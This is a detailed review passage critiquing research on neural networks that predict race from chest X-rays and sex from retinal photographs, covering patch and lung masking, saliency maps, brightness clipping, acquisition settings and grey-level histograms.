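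*RadDiff* (2026) reports a race classifier built on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small squares and relates them to one another. The researchers trained it on 15,000 chest X-rays, 5,000 each from White, Asian and Black patients. They then selected images that it assigned to the White or Asian group with more than 95% confidence, and had their system describe in words how the two sets differed. They conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive the classifier's performance. The comparison can find confounders that correlate with the predictions, but it cannot establish how much they contribute, because the researchers did not remove any of them and measure the remaining performance.

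In *Lost in Translation*, Bachina (2026) addresses the limitation to American hospitals instead. Bachina takes ResNet-34 classifiers for sex, age and race trained on US chest X-rays and tests them on ten collections from four continents, hypothesizing that they will do poorly outside the United States. Neither this study nor *RadDiff* uses frequency filters, and nobody appears to have repeated the band-by-band experiments on a network from 2025 or 2026. The published scores for individual bands still come from one network design trained on one hospital's X-rays.

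## Race from chest X-rays: cropping, masking and brightness clipping

A frequency filter acts on the whole X-ray, so it doesn't show where in the image a network finds its cue. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also hid or isolated parts of the image, partly to rule out radiographic markers, the small letters that technicians place near the edge of an X-ray, often in a top corner. They trained new networks on the altered images for the patch and brightness experiments, but altered only the test images for the lung and saliency masks.

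### One ninth of the image

The team divided each MIMIC-CXR image into a grid of three by three patches. In one series, it blacked out a single patch and trained a DenseNet-121 on the rest. In the other, it kept a single patch, enlarged it to the size of the original image and trained a network on that alone. These are the AUCs for White patients against all others:

| Row of the grid | Without one patch (left, centre, right) | With only one patch (left, centre, right) |
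|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.91, 0.90, 0.91 | 0.87, 0.88, 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.91, 0.91, 0.91 | 0.81, 0.82, 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.91, 0.91, 0.91 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.75 |

The AUC stays at 0.90 or 0.91 whichever patch is missing, so no single patch is necessary, and a marker in one corner cannot be the only cue. The centre patch alone gives an AUC of 0.82, and a technician has no reason to put a marker there.

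Banerjee and colleagues conclude that in most cases one ninth of the image performs "almost on-par" with the whole. In the journal version, Gichoya and colleagues strengthen this to "almost identical". The scores support the claim only loosely, and only for the top row. The whole X-ray scored 0.94 for White patients, or perhaps 0.91 if the patch experiments had the same lower baseline as the frequency bands. This means a network puts 6% to 9% of pairs in the wrong order when it sees the whole image. It gets 12% or 13% wrong with a patch from the top row, 18% or 19% with one from the middle row, and 40% with the bottom centre patch, which is not far from guessing. All six patches in the middle and bottom rows score at least 0.09 below the whole image.

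The patches also seem to contain much of the same information, as neighbouring frequency bands do. If their evidence were independent, the same bell-curve calculation would give a combined AUC above 0.99 for all nine patches and 0.98 for the three top patches alone, but the whole image has a lower AUC than both.

Banerjee and colleagues do not say whether they cut out the patches before or after shrinking the X-rays. If they cut them from images already reduced to 224 pixels a side, each patch held about 75 × 75 pixels. Whole X-rays shrunk to 60 and 80 pixels a side gave 0.87 and 0.92 for White patients, so a top patch would be nearly as informative as an entire chest X-ray with the same number of pixels. If they cut the patches from the full-size originals, each one contained detail three times finer than the whole-image network received, and that extra detail could account for part of the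 0.88.

The top row usually shows the collarbones, shoulders and upper lungs. Collarbone position and upper-lung size were among the candidate cues from the generative study described earlier. But the top row also contains the neck, the empty background beside it and most of the markers, so its high scores could come from either anatomy or technicians' habits. The left and right columns have the same scores, so a marker that always sits on one side is a less likely cue. However, the random left-right flips during training could also have evened out the two columns.

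### The lungs and everything else

For the next experiment, a segmentation network called TernausNet traced the lungs. The team checked the outlines by hand and discarded poor ones, which left X-rays of 1,001 White, 870 Black and 842 Asian patients. The team then tested a DenseNet-121 trained on intact X-rays on images showing only the lungs against a blank background and on images with the lungs blanked out.

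| Test images | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Everything except the lungs | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Lungs only | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Both versions of the study conclude that the network combines information from all parts of the image. The experiment is a poor basis for the stronger claim that most of the information lies outside the lungs.

A chest X-ray flattens the whole depth of the chest into one image, so the area inside the lung outline also shows the ribs, shoulder blades, muscle and skin in front of and behind the lungs. Parts of the lungs also lie behind the heart and below the top of the diaphragm, outside a normal lung mask, so an image with the lungs masked out still contains a good deal of lung. *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks* (2024) compares masks of this kind with CT scans and finds that they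 miss 27% of lung volume on average, and 33% of the left lung.

The network had also never been trained on images showing only the lungs on a blank background, and this alone can lower the score. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) suggests how large this effect can be in disease diagnosis. The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks on intact X-rays from the PadChest collection, then tested them on images with only the lungs and images with the lungs removed. For all five diseases, the networks did better with the lungs removed. For three of them, including pneumonia and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the lungs alone gave scores near or below chance. But networks trained and tested on the same kind of masked image all reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion.

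Sourget and colleagues suspect that their networks used shortcuts outside the lungs, and they may be right. But the gain from retraining shows that the lung images held far more information than the original networks extracted. The same could be true of race, so the scores of 0.68 to 0.74 are best treated as a minimum for how much information about race the lung area contains. Only retraining would show how much more there is.

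### What the outline of a mask gives away

A mask that follows the edge of the lungs hides their texture but preserves their shape. The outline shows how tall and wide the lungs are, how far the heart extends and how high the diaphragm sits. If any of these differ between groups, or if technicians position their patients differently, the outline alone can help a model predict race. The outline is the same in both masked versions of an X-ray, so any cue in it remains available in both.

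Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, put this leakage into a formula. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image. I(a; b) is the mutual information between a and b, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and a bar means "given". Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

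The left side is all the information about the class that a newly trained network could find in the masked image. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is usually what the experimenter wants to measure. I(M; C) is the information in the shape and position of the mask, and the last term subtracts whatever part of this cannot be recovered from the masked image. If the hidden pixels have a reserved value that marks them as missing, the whole mask is visible in the image, so the last term is zero and all the mask's information counts towards the score.

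Rong and colleagues describe a task in which a network must tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. If each side is equally likely, the answer carries one bit of information. When a mask exactly covers the object, the remaining pixels add nothing, but the mask's position supplies the full bit. A network retrained on the masked pictures can therefore name the side without error.

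Unlike the lung test, the nine-patch test avoids this problem because the black square is the same for every patient, so I(M; C) is zero. The formula concerns retrained networks, however. A network trained on intact X-rays can benefit from the mask's outline only if it already responds to such shapes, as networks for ordinary photographs do at least sometimes. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports tests with masks shaped like the objects they covered. For objects with a recognizable shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks, blacking out the object reduced accuracy much less than did a masking method that depends less on the mask's shape.

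A direct control would be to train a network on only the lung silhouettes, white on black, and measure how well it predicts race. Sourget and colleagues replaced the lung outline with a rectangular bounding box to remove the shape information. This helps, but the box still reveals the lungs' height and width. A fixed-size box centred on the lungs would hide those too.

### Hiding what a saliency map marks

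The lung masks divide the image by anatomy. The team also chose which region to hide by using a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image to which a model's output is estimated to be most sensitive. They made the map with Grad-CAM, a method Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017.

Grad-CAM starts from the last convolutional layer, where each filter has produced a small map of how strongly it responds at each position. For a chosen class, such as "Black", the method calculates how much the class score would change if the responses in a map increased slightly. The average of these gradients over all positions is the weight of that map. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

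weight of map *k* = average of ∂(class score) / ∂(map *k*) over all positions

saliency = max(0, sum over *k* of weight *k* × map *k*)

If one filter has a weight of 2 and a response of 3 at some position, and another has a weight of −1 and a response of 1, the saliency there is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The software enlarges the resulting map and lays it over the X-ray as a heat map. DenseNet-121 shrinks a 224 × 224-pixel image 32-fold in each dimension before its last layer, so the map has only 7 × 7 cells before it is enlarged. On an X-ray 40 cm wide, each cell is almost 6 cm wide, even if the enlarged map looks smooth.

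To turn the heat map into a mask, the team selected every pixel whose blue channel exceeded 0.1 and covered the smallest rectangle containing them all. If a map marks both shoulders, that rectangle also hides everything between them. The selection also depends on the colour scale. A common scale runs from blue for low saliency to red for high, so the low-saliency pixels contain the most blue. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code to see which pixels the rule selected.

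The team then tested the network trained on intact X-rays on the masked images. Its AUC fell, but the reported figures disagree:

- The table in the preprint's supplement gives 0.88 for Asian, 0.79 for Black and 0.79 for White patients.
- In the preprint's main text, Banerjee and colleagues call this a slight decrease and put the AUC above 0.86, which is true only of the Asian figure.
- In the journal article, Gichoya and colleagues report values of at least 0.67.

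Even a fall from 0.94 to 0.79 more than triples the share of pairs in the wrong order, from 6% to 21%. But it does not show that the hidden region was especially important, because the team reports no comparison with rectangles of the same size elsewhere on the X-ray. That comparison would show how much of the loss comes from covering any large area.

Five radiologists also inspected Grad-CAM heat maps for randomly chosen patients of each race, including some whom the network had misclassified. They found no anatomical structure that the maps marked consistently. The team found the same for X-rays of the hand and neck and for mammograms. This may reflect the limits of Grad-CAM more than the nature of the cue. *Probing an AI regression model for hand bone age determination* argues that the method works well for locating an object, such as a dog against a background, but is unsatisfactory when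 most of the image contains relevant information.

In *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods*, Konate, Lebrat and colleagues (2025) applied eight saliency methods to a network that predicts race from chest X-rays. They tested whether the region each method marked was enough to predict race, and whether removing it misled the network. When the region covered 30% of the image, only the method called RISE passed both tests. RISE hides random parts of an image many times and records how the output changes, as *A Comprehensive Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computer Vision* explains. This resembles the Bubbles experiments on people.

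This result qualifies the claim that no region matters. For a given X-ray and network, the prediction can depend largely on a region covering about a third of the image. That region may differ from patient to patient, though, and a test that hides parts of the image favors RISE, which also builds its maps by hiding parts of the image. Konate and colleagues advise caution because nobody knows the correct map for this task.

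### Slices of a CT scan

A CT scan consists of many cross-sections of the chest, and the team's CT network classified each one separately as coming from a Black or a White patient. It performed similarly in the upper, middle and lower chest, which rules out a cue found at only one height. Every slice was an ordinary, intact image, so the test avoids unfamiliar masks and outlines that could reveal race. But each slice shows a complete ring of skin, fat, muscle and bone around the organs, so the test does not show which tissues the network used. A scanner setting can also affect all slices of a scan alike.

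CT slices from the lower chest did as well as those from the upper chest, which is somewhat surprising given how little the bottom patches of the X-rays revealed. The CT and X-ray results may differ because a CT slice always includes the whole width and depth of the body, while the bottom centre patch of an X-ray shows mainly overlapping soft tissue and spine with little contrast.

Averaging the predictions over a whole scan helped surprisingly little, raising the AUC from 0.92 for single slices to 0.96. The collection used for training had 198,475 slices from 512 patients, almost 390 per patient. Under the bell-curve assumption, averaging *n* independent slices multiplies the separation between the groups by √*n*, so only about 1.6 independent slices would give the same gain. On scans from two other sources, the AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.87 and from 0.83 to 0.90, each equivalent to averaging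 about 1.8 independent slices.

Adjacent slices are nearly identical, so the 390 slices don't provide 390 independent pieces of evidence. Even so, the gain should be larger if the shoulders, the heart region and the upper abdomen each had a separate cue. The network apparently tends to misclassify the same patients at every height. The first collection's test set has only about 60 patients, so a few unusual scans could affect the estimate, although the two other sources show the same pattern.

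### Clipping the bright pixels

Earlier studies had found that Black Americans have higher bone mineral density on average than White Americans, and denser bone looks brighter on an X-ray. Banerjee and colleagues therefore suspected that models might use bone density to infer race. To remove this information, they clipped the brightness of every pixel at 60% of the maximum, so pixels at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% would become 30%, 50%, 60% and 60%. They then trained new DenseNet-121 networks on the clipped images.

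For Black patients, the AUC was 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert it was 0.94 in the preprint and 0.945 in the journal version. The MIMIC-CXR score is slightly higher than the 0.94 the same type of network reached on intact images, which again suggests that small differences between the experiments mean little.

The clipped X-rays show only that the network does not need differences among the brightest pixels, although Banerjee and colleagues describe them as images with the bone density information removed. A pixel's brightness depends on everything the X-ray beam passes through, not just bone. A rib in front of the air-filled lungs may stay below the 60% limit and keep its full contrast, while the heart or the abdomen may exceed the limit even where there is no bone. Where clipping flattens a bone completely, its outline against darker tissue can still be visible, much like the outline of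 a lung mask.

Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that they had no way to check whether bone tissue remained in the images. They suggest that future work could isolate different signals before the image is reconstructed. Dual-energy radiography already comes close to this, combining exposures at two X-ray energies to produce separate images of bone and soft tissue. Training on the soft-tissue images would be a much better test of the bone hypothesis. Until someone does this, bone remains a serious candidate, particularly since the generative study also pointed to it.

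### What "not localised" could mean

Gichoya and colleagues call the patch, slice and saliency experiments "non-contributory" because no region consistently informed the predictions. The results do rule out a single small cue in a fixed place, but they are compatible with at least three other possibilities. The models might use separate, redundant cues, such as the collarbones at the top and the breast tissue lower down. They might use one kind of cue that occurs all over the chest, such as the brightness of the ribs. Or they might use a global property of the image, such as contrast that depends on the exposure or later processing.

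The calculations for patches and CT slices are some evidence against separate cues, because the regions share so much information. But separate cues could overlap in the same patients, as with the frequency bands. The bottom centre patch's score of 0.60 is evidence against a global property, which should be present everywhere, unless that patch has too little structure to reveal it.

Later studies of image regions have not settled the question. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, by Sutariya and Petersen (2026), describes racial shortcuts in chest X-rays as diffuse but reports that cropping to a box around the lungs can reduce them in disease classifiers. The pattern is clearer in heart MRI scans, where *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that networks predicted race almost as well after the researchers removed the heart from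 the images, but less well from tight crops around the heart. Grad-CAM maps highlighted image artefacts and the fat under the skin. This fat also appears along the sides of a chest X-ray, so researchers could retrain a network and test it on that fat alone.

Further experiments on patches could distinguish the three explanations. The table gives the result that each would lead one to expect:

| Experiment | Separate local cues | One kind of cue all over the chest | Global property |
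|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one patch, test on another | Near chance | Good where both patches contain the cue | Good for most pairs of patches |
| Compare the errors of networks trained on different patches | Mostly different patients | Mostly the same patients | Mostly the same patients |
| Equalise brightness and contrast in every patch, then retrain | Small loss | Loss depends on the cue | Large loss if contrast is the cue |
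| Retrain on background outside the body only | Near chance | Near chance | Above chance if the scanner or processing leaves a trace there |

Comparing errors would require no new training if the team still has the patch networks' predictions. The background test would need to exclude the edge of the body, because that edge is itself an outline. Narrow strips from the edge of the frame, all the same size and without markers, would do this.

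Larger masks would also help. Sourget and colleagues gradually widened their lung masks and recorded how performance changed, but they didn't retrain at each step. For race, one could black out two patches at a time, then three, then whole rows, and retrain each time. If performance held up until only the bottom row remained, the information would be highly redundant. If it fell sharply once the whole top row was masked, the upper chest would contain information that the other regions only partly replace.

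## Race from chest X-rays: exposure, field of view and grey levels

A global property of the image would explain why networks can still predict race after heavy filtering and cropping, and that property need not be anatomical. Technicians choose how much radiation to use, where the beam enters the body and how much of the body to include. Software then sets how dark or bright the image looks. If any of these settings differ between groups of patients, a network can use the difference to predict race.

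### From the X-ray beam to a grey level

An X-ray tube sends a beam through the chest onto a detector. The tube voltage determines how penetrating the beam is, and a higher voltage reduces the contrast between bone and soft tissue. The exposure, measured in milliampere-seconds (mAs), determines the amount of radiation, and less radiation makes the image noisier.

The *view position* is the direction of the beam. Patients who can stand usually face the detector while the beam enters through the back, which gives a posteroanterior (PA) view. For patients too ill to stand, a technician brings a portable machine to the bed and the beam enters from the front, which gives an anteroposterior (AP) view. The heart is further from the detector in an AP view and casts a larger shadow. Its magnification is the distance from tube to detector divided by the distance from tube to heart. With typical distances,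 this might be 180/172 = 1.05 for a PA view and 100/85 = 1.18 for a portable AP view, so the same heart looks about 12% wider in the AP view.

The *field of view* is the area the image covers. A wide field of view includes more of the neck, arms and empty background, so the chest is smaller once software shrinks the image to the network's input size.

*Windowing* converts detector values, which often run into the thousands, into the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image file. A window has a centre *c* and a width *w*, and a detector value *v* becomes

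grey level = 255 × (*v* − *c* + *w*/2) / *w*

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 255 set to 255. Here are two tissues with detector values of 1,500 and 2,500, shown through three windows centred on 2,000:

| Window width | Grey level of first tissue | Grey level of second tissue | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.6 | 159.4 | 63.8 | 127.5 |
| 2,000 | 63.8 | 191.3 | 127.5 | 127.5 |
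| 1,000 | 0 | 255 | 255 | 127.5 |

A narrower window increases contrast across the whole image. If no pixel values are clipped, it multiplies every frequency component by the same factor, except the constant component, which sets the average brightness. A difference in window width could therefore show up in every frequency band, much as race did in the 2022 filter experiments.

### How patients at one hospital can differ

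In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues name scanner settings, equipment and technicians' preferences as possible explanations, but consider them insufficient on their own, partly because all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert were X-rayed in the same locations and by the same processes, "independent of race". In the journal version, Gichoya and colleagues write "presumably independently of race".

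X-rays from a single hospital can come from several imaging processes. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* reports that 60.5% of the frontal X-rays in MIMIC-CXR are portable AP views, from a population with many intensive-care and emergency patients. Stanford's *Hidden Racial Variables* describes a subtler difference, where two imaging rooms in one hospital may have the same equipment but staff who learned to position patients differently.

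View position is also associated with illness. In 112,104 X-rays from another public collection, *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* found more labelled abnormalities in AP than in PA views. The odds of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, were more than three times as high, and the associations held after adjustment for age and sex. The study is observational, so it can't separate the effect of the view from that of sicker patients getting portable X-rays. If one racial group arrives more often through the emergency department, its images will differ in view, framing and visible disease.

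### One scanner, one hospital, and photographs of X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues ran three checks on image acquisition. In the first, they trained networks on chest X-rays and mammograms from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location, and race prediction remained robust. This is good evidence that the networks were not merely inferring race from the machine or building where an image was taken, based on which patients tend to go there. It does not rule out that they used settings that vary from patient to patient on the same machine.

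For the second check, they used CheXphoto, a collection of photographed CheXpert X-rays. Performance fell but stayed above chance, and they infer that some signal survives a different image acquisition. But a photograph of an X-ray keeps the original view, framing and much of the contrast, so whatever the technician did differently for different patients is still in the picture. The test is closer to adding blur and noise than to retaking the X-ray under other conditions, and it provides little evidence about the role of the original settings.

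The third check used average pixel thresholds for different tissues and gave an AUC of 0.50. Networks had also done well on images whose overall brightness had been filtered out, so average brightness seems to be neither sufficient nor necessary for predicting race. But an average is a very crude summary. In the window table, it is 127.5 in every row even though the contrast quadruples. The three rows would have clearly different histograms, which count the pixels at each grey level.

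### Predicting race from a histogram

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested how well race can be predicted from a histogram of an image's grey levels. They used 298,827 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and from academic centres in Indianapolis, Atlanta and Minneapolis. For each image, they counted the pixels at each grey level and converted the counts to percentages. They dropped level zero, which often comes from later processing such as rotation. The remaining 255 numbers per image contain no information about where the pixels were.

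They then trained feed-forward neural networks and decision trees on the histograms. The best feed-forward network, chosen after trying 500 designs, reached an AUC of 0.692. Decision trees split the data by a series of yes-or-no tests on the histogram values, and were used either singly or in large combinations (random forests and gradient-boosted trees). The main result is an AUC of 0.772, for gradient-boosted trees that separated Black patients from all others in the pooled data.

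The trees' AUC of 0.772 may be a mistake, because the same table gives them an accuracy of only 68.5%. About a quarter of the images show Black patients, so always answering "not Black" would be right about 75% of the time. The feed-forward network has an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.684 on the same task. The trees' two figures were probably swapped, which would make their AUC about 0.685. A badly chosen threshold could also explain the low accuracy, so the authors would have to confirm the swap.

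Pooling the collections creates a further problem, because Black patients account for about 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 40% of the rest. The AUC of a yes-or-no feature that is present in a share *p* of one group and a share *q* of the other is

AUC = 0.5 + (*p* − *q*)/2

About 72% of the images of non-Black patients come from MIMIC-CXR, compared with 45% of those of Black patients. A classifier that recognised only whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would therefore score about 0.63. Each collection had gone through its own conversion to grey levels, so a classifier could easily tell from an image's histogram which collection it came from.

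The results within single collections avoid this problem. The best tree models separated Black from White patients with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.74, so the histogram contains some information about race, but not much. The largest collection, MIMIC-CXR, was near the bottom of this range at 0.62. Its images were already in 8-bit format when the team obtained them, and earlier contrast processing may have removed part of the difference between the groups.

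It is less clear why the grey-level counts carry information about race. Burns and colleagues found that X-rays of Black patients had, on average, more pixels at levels 10 to 65, which correspond roughly to background, skin, muscle and some lung, and fewer at 170 to 190, which include bone. The team had scaled each of the hospitals' own images by its brightest pixel, so denser bone, which might seem to make an image brighter, could darken the rest of it by raising the maximum. For example, a tissue with a detector value of 2,000 becomes about 170 if the brightest pixel is 3,000, but 128 if it is 4,000. A metal implant or a lead marker could have the same effect, and a wider field of view would also add dark pixels. Burns and colleagues note that the counts still reflect body build.

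They present the study as a follow-up to the 2022 filter experiments, which they take to show racial information at both ends of the greyscale. This confuses spatial frequency with brightness. Frequency filters separate coarse from fine detail, whereas a histogram separates dark pixels from bright ones. Coarse and fine detail can each be dark or bright, so neither experiment can confirm the other.

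### The same machine, voltage and exposure

The most informative part of the study is a comparison within the Atlanta data. Burns and colleagues took images from a single model of X-ray machine, then further restricted the voltage, the exposure or both. They trained one network on histograms and another on the full images. These are the AUCs for separating Black from White patients:

| Restriction | Histogram only | Full image |
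|---|---|---|
| Same machine model | 0.652 | 0.99 |
| Same voltage as well | 0.735 | 0.99 |
| Exposure of 1 to 4 mAs as well | 0.662 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.99 |

Differences in voltage or exposure evidently aren't necessary for predicting race. The machine, a Carestream DRX-Revolution, is a mobile unit, so most of these images were probably AP views. If so, the test also held view position roughly constant, and the full-image network still ranked the patients almost without error.

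The variation in the histogram column is harder to interpret. Burns and colleagues trained and evaluated each network once, and some related results suggest errors in the labels. For example, their AUC for predicting gender from histograms is 0.746 without restrictions and 0.254 with restricted exposure. Reversing the second network's answers would turn 0.254 into exactly 0.746, so someone may have swapped the two classes. In the strictest test, on 5,718 images of male inpatients aged 60 to 80, the histogram network scored 0.686 for race, so the signal at least does not disappear when these factors are fixed.

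The gap between the two columns suggests that the histogram's contribution may be small. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the frequency bands, an AUC of 0.99 corresponds to a separation of 3.29 standard deviations, and an AUC of 0.652 to 0.55. If the histogram's evidence were independent of the rest, removing it would leave a separation of √(3.29² − 0.55²) = 3.24, which is still an AUC of about 0.99. A network may well use grey levels even if removing them has no visible effect on its score.

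### View position and missed diagnoses

In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Lotter simulated changes in window width and field of view instead of restricting the data, and also examined view position. Sutariya and Petersen cite the study for the finding that technical parameters such as view position contribute substantially to race detection, and they excluded lateral X-rays from their own experiments for that reason.

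Changing the view from PA to AP could shift a network's race score for a patient considerably, even if the view explains only a small part of the network's overall performance. Suppose that 70% of one group's X-rays are AP views, compared with 50% of the other's. By the formula for yes-or-no features, the view alone gives an AUC of 0.60. An AUC of 0.97 would require a difference of 94 percentage points, for example 97% in one group and 3% in the other.

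View position may matter more for diagnosis. A classifier underdiagnoses when it labels sick patients healthy, and the concern is that this happens more often in some racial groups. According to the full title of Lotter's study, mitigating the acquisition factors reduced this bias. Suppose, for example, that a disease classifier has learned that AP views usually come from sicker patients and adds 0.1 to the score of each one. A sick patient who scores 0.45 on a PA view would score 0.55 on an AP view. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would miss the disease on the PA view and detect it on the AP view. It would then miss more cases in any group that has fewer AP views, even if it had learned nothing about race. A separate threshold for each view would remove this difference.

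A recent study of disease classifiers suggests that view position accounts for only part of the racial differences. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models for differences in the false-positive rate, the share of patients without a disease whom a model flags as having it. The researchers averaged the differences within subgroups of similar patients and counted the models with a significant result:

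| Compared within the same | Models with a significant race difference (of 117) |
|---|---|
| Hospital | 114 |
| Hospital and view | 102 |
| Hospital and age band | 103 |
| Hospital, view and age band | 88 |

These figures count significant tests and don't measure the size of effects. Splitting the data into smaller subgroups reduces statistical power, which may explain some of the fall from 114 to 88. False positives are also the opposite error to a missed disease. But the difference persists in three quarters of the models when view and age are held constant, so correcting for view would probably not remove it.

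Age and sex raise the same problem as view, because they affect both the image and who is in the sample. Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, trained a network on CheXpert to separate White from non-White patients and tested it on MIMIC-CXR. They varied the mix of men and women in each group of test patients, and then the mix of patients under and over 40. From one end of the range to the other, the AUC fell from about 0.93 to 0.87 for sex and 0.85 for age. They conclude from this that confounding features may be the primary route to race prediction.

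Their results support a weaker conclusion. They define a skew of *x*% to mean that *x*% of the White patients are female and *x*% of the non-White patients are male. Read literally, this definition makes all the White patients male at 0% and female at 100%, with the reverse for non-White patients. Going from 0% to 100% therefore completely reverses the link between sex and race, yet it lowers the AUC by only 0.06. The network probably uses signs of sex and age to some extent, but most of its ability to predict race must come from something else.

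### Devices and illness in confidently classified images

*RadDiff* attributes race prediction mainly to non-biological confounders. It used a much weaker race classifier than Gichoya and colleagues did, with a validation accuracy of about 75% for three equally common groups. It then compared the X-rays that the classifier confidently assigned to the White and Asian groups. First, one model captioned random samples of 20 images from each set, and a language model proposed differences between the sets. Then another model measured how well every image in both sets matched each proposed description, and the system ranked the descriptions by the difference in average match between the sets.

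The top descriptions for the White set included a large hiatal hernia, fluid around the lungs, breathing tubes at a certain height, and ports (implanted devices for injecting drugs) that ended near the heart. Seven of the top ten descriptions for the Asian set emphasised normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs, compared with none of the top descriptions for the White set. The researchers interpret the devices as a sign of institutional practice and the difference in normal findings as a sign of underdiagnosis.

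The second interpretation does not follow, because the classifier predicts race and makes no diagnoses that could be wrong. If the White patients in the sample were sicker, accurate captions would show the same difference. The tubes and ports reflect treatment and therefore illness, not the settings of the X-ray machine. Illness can differ between groups in a hospital's records for many reasons.

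Selecting images by the classifier's confidence also limits the comparison, because it leaves out uncertain cases and may exaggerate any feature that correlates with a confident answer. For example, if the classifier used only the brightness of the ribs, and patients with pale ribs also had more ports, the comparison would list ports as a difference even though removing them from the images would not change the classifier's output. Selecting by confidence does, however, link the differences to that output, which a comparison by patients' actual race would not do.

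The system may also be unable to describe the actual cue, because it relies on models trained on radiology images and reports, and the reports describe diseases and devices far more often than window width or rib brightness. There was no known answer for race to check its descriptions against. On *RadDiff*'s benchmark, where radiologists had checked the correct answers, its top-ranked description earned 47% of the available credit on average, and 23% on the hard cases.

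Rare devices can't account for much of the performance. If 20% of the White patients and 5% of the Asian patients had a port, ports alone would give an AUC of 0.575. Many such features together could do better, but then a classifier given disease labels, age, sex and body size should also do well, and in the Emory data it reached an AUC of only 0.65. *RadDiff* is more useful as a source of hypotheses. A direct test would match the groups for devices and illness, or digitally erase the tubes, and measure how far the AUC fell.

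### Changing one setting at a time

A simulated change in window width alters one property of an X-ray within its normal range. Blur, noise and random masks damage many cues at once and produce images unlike any that a hospital would store, so the resulting changes in the race score are harder to interpret. With window width, the experimenter can also predict which way the score should move. If X-rays of Black patients usually have higher contrast, narrowing the window should raise the predicted probability that a patient is Black, and widening it should lower that probability. If the scores do not move, window width probably matters little to that network. Blur, noise and masks allow no such specific prediction, because almost any explanation is compatible with some loss of performance.

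A test that narrows the field of view changes the scale but also removes the arms and neck. A change in view position can't be simulated from one flat image, because the heart and ribs would have to change size by different amounts. Researchers therefore have to compare real AP and PA images, but the patients in them usually differ in health too.

Sutariya and Petersen standardised the contrast and field of view of chest X-rays for disease classifiers, then measured how well a second classifier could read race from the disease classifiers' internal features. To standardise contrast, they divided each X-ray into small tiles and evened out the grey levels within each one. On CheXpert, which they had kept for external testing, the AUC for race was 0.624 with this treatment and 0.623 without. To standardise field of view, they cropped each image to the lungs, which lowered the AUC to 0.593 while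 the diagnostic score hardly changed (0.738 compared with 0.742). On MIMIC-CXR, the dataset used to train the disease classifiers, neither treatment made any difference.

These results suggest that framing contributes some race information and contrast contributes little, at least to what a disease classifier retains. The team retrained the classifiers for each treatment, so a network that lost one cue could have learned another. Cropping to the lungs also removes the shoulders and the fat along the sides of the chest, so the drop to 0.593 is not necessarily due to the field of view.

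Acquisition therefore influences race scores, and may matter considerably for diagnostic errors, but the evidence does not support it as the main explanation of AUCs near 0.99. Burns and colleagues' full-image network reached that level with machine model, voltage and exposure fixed, and the 2022 networks kept most of their performance at other hospitals. The remaining signal could come from anatomy, body composition, or habits of positioning and processing that American hospitals share. Researchers could separate these by retraining a race classifier on X-rays of one view from one machine, all cropped to the same landmarks and converted from the raw detector values with the same window. If the AUC stayed near 0.99, acquisition could explain little of it, apart from how the patient stood or lay in front of the detector.

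## Sex and race from photographs of the retina

Photographs of the retina are easier to divide into separate tissues than chest X-rays. They are taken through the pupil and show the back of the eye (the fundus), typically covering an angle of 45 degrees. The *optic disc* is a pale circle where the nerve fibres leave the eye and the main arteries and veins enter and branch out. These vessels arch above and below the *macula*, a darker area whose centre, the *fovea*, provides the sharpest vision. The colour of the remaining background depends largely on the pigment melanin.

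### Predicting sex

*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan et al., 2017) showed that neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists cannot do. Networks trained on photographs of 284,335 patients reached an AUC of 0.97 for sex on new patients from two collections, UK Biobank and EyePACS. UK Biobank is a research study of mostly White British adults, and EyePACS is an American screening service for diabetic eye disease whose patients were mostly Hispanic. Both collections had also supplied training images, so neither test was external.

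To find which regions of the image the predictions relied on, the team trained a smaller network with *soft attention*, a component that weights each position in the image to produce a heat map. Three ophthalmologists, who did not know what the network was predicting, marked the features each map highlighted. Of 100 maps for sex, 78 highlighted the optic disc, 71 the vessels and 50 nonspecific areas. For body-mass index, 99 of 100 maps highlighted nonspecific areas.

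These maps are weak evidence about the network that scored 0.97 because they come from a different, less powerful network. The percentages also include no category for the macula, although the ophthalmologists repeatedly reported that the maps for sex highlighted it (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021, *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*).

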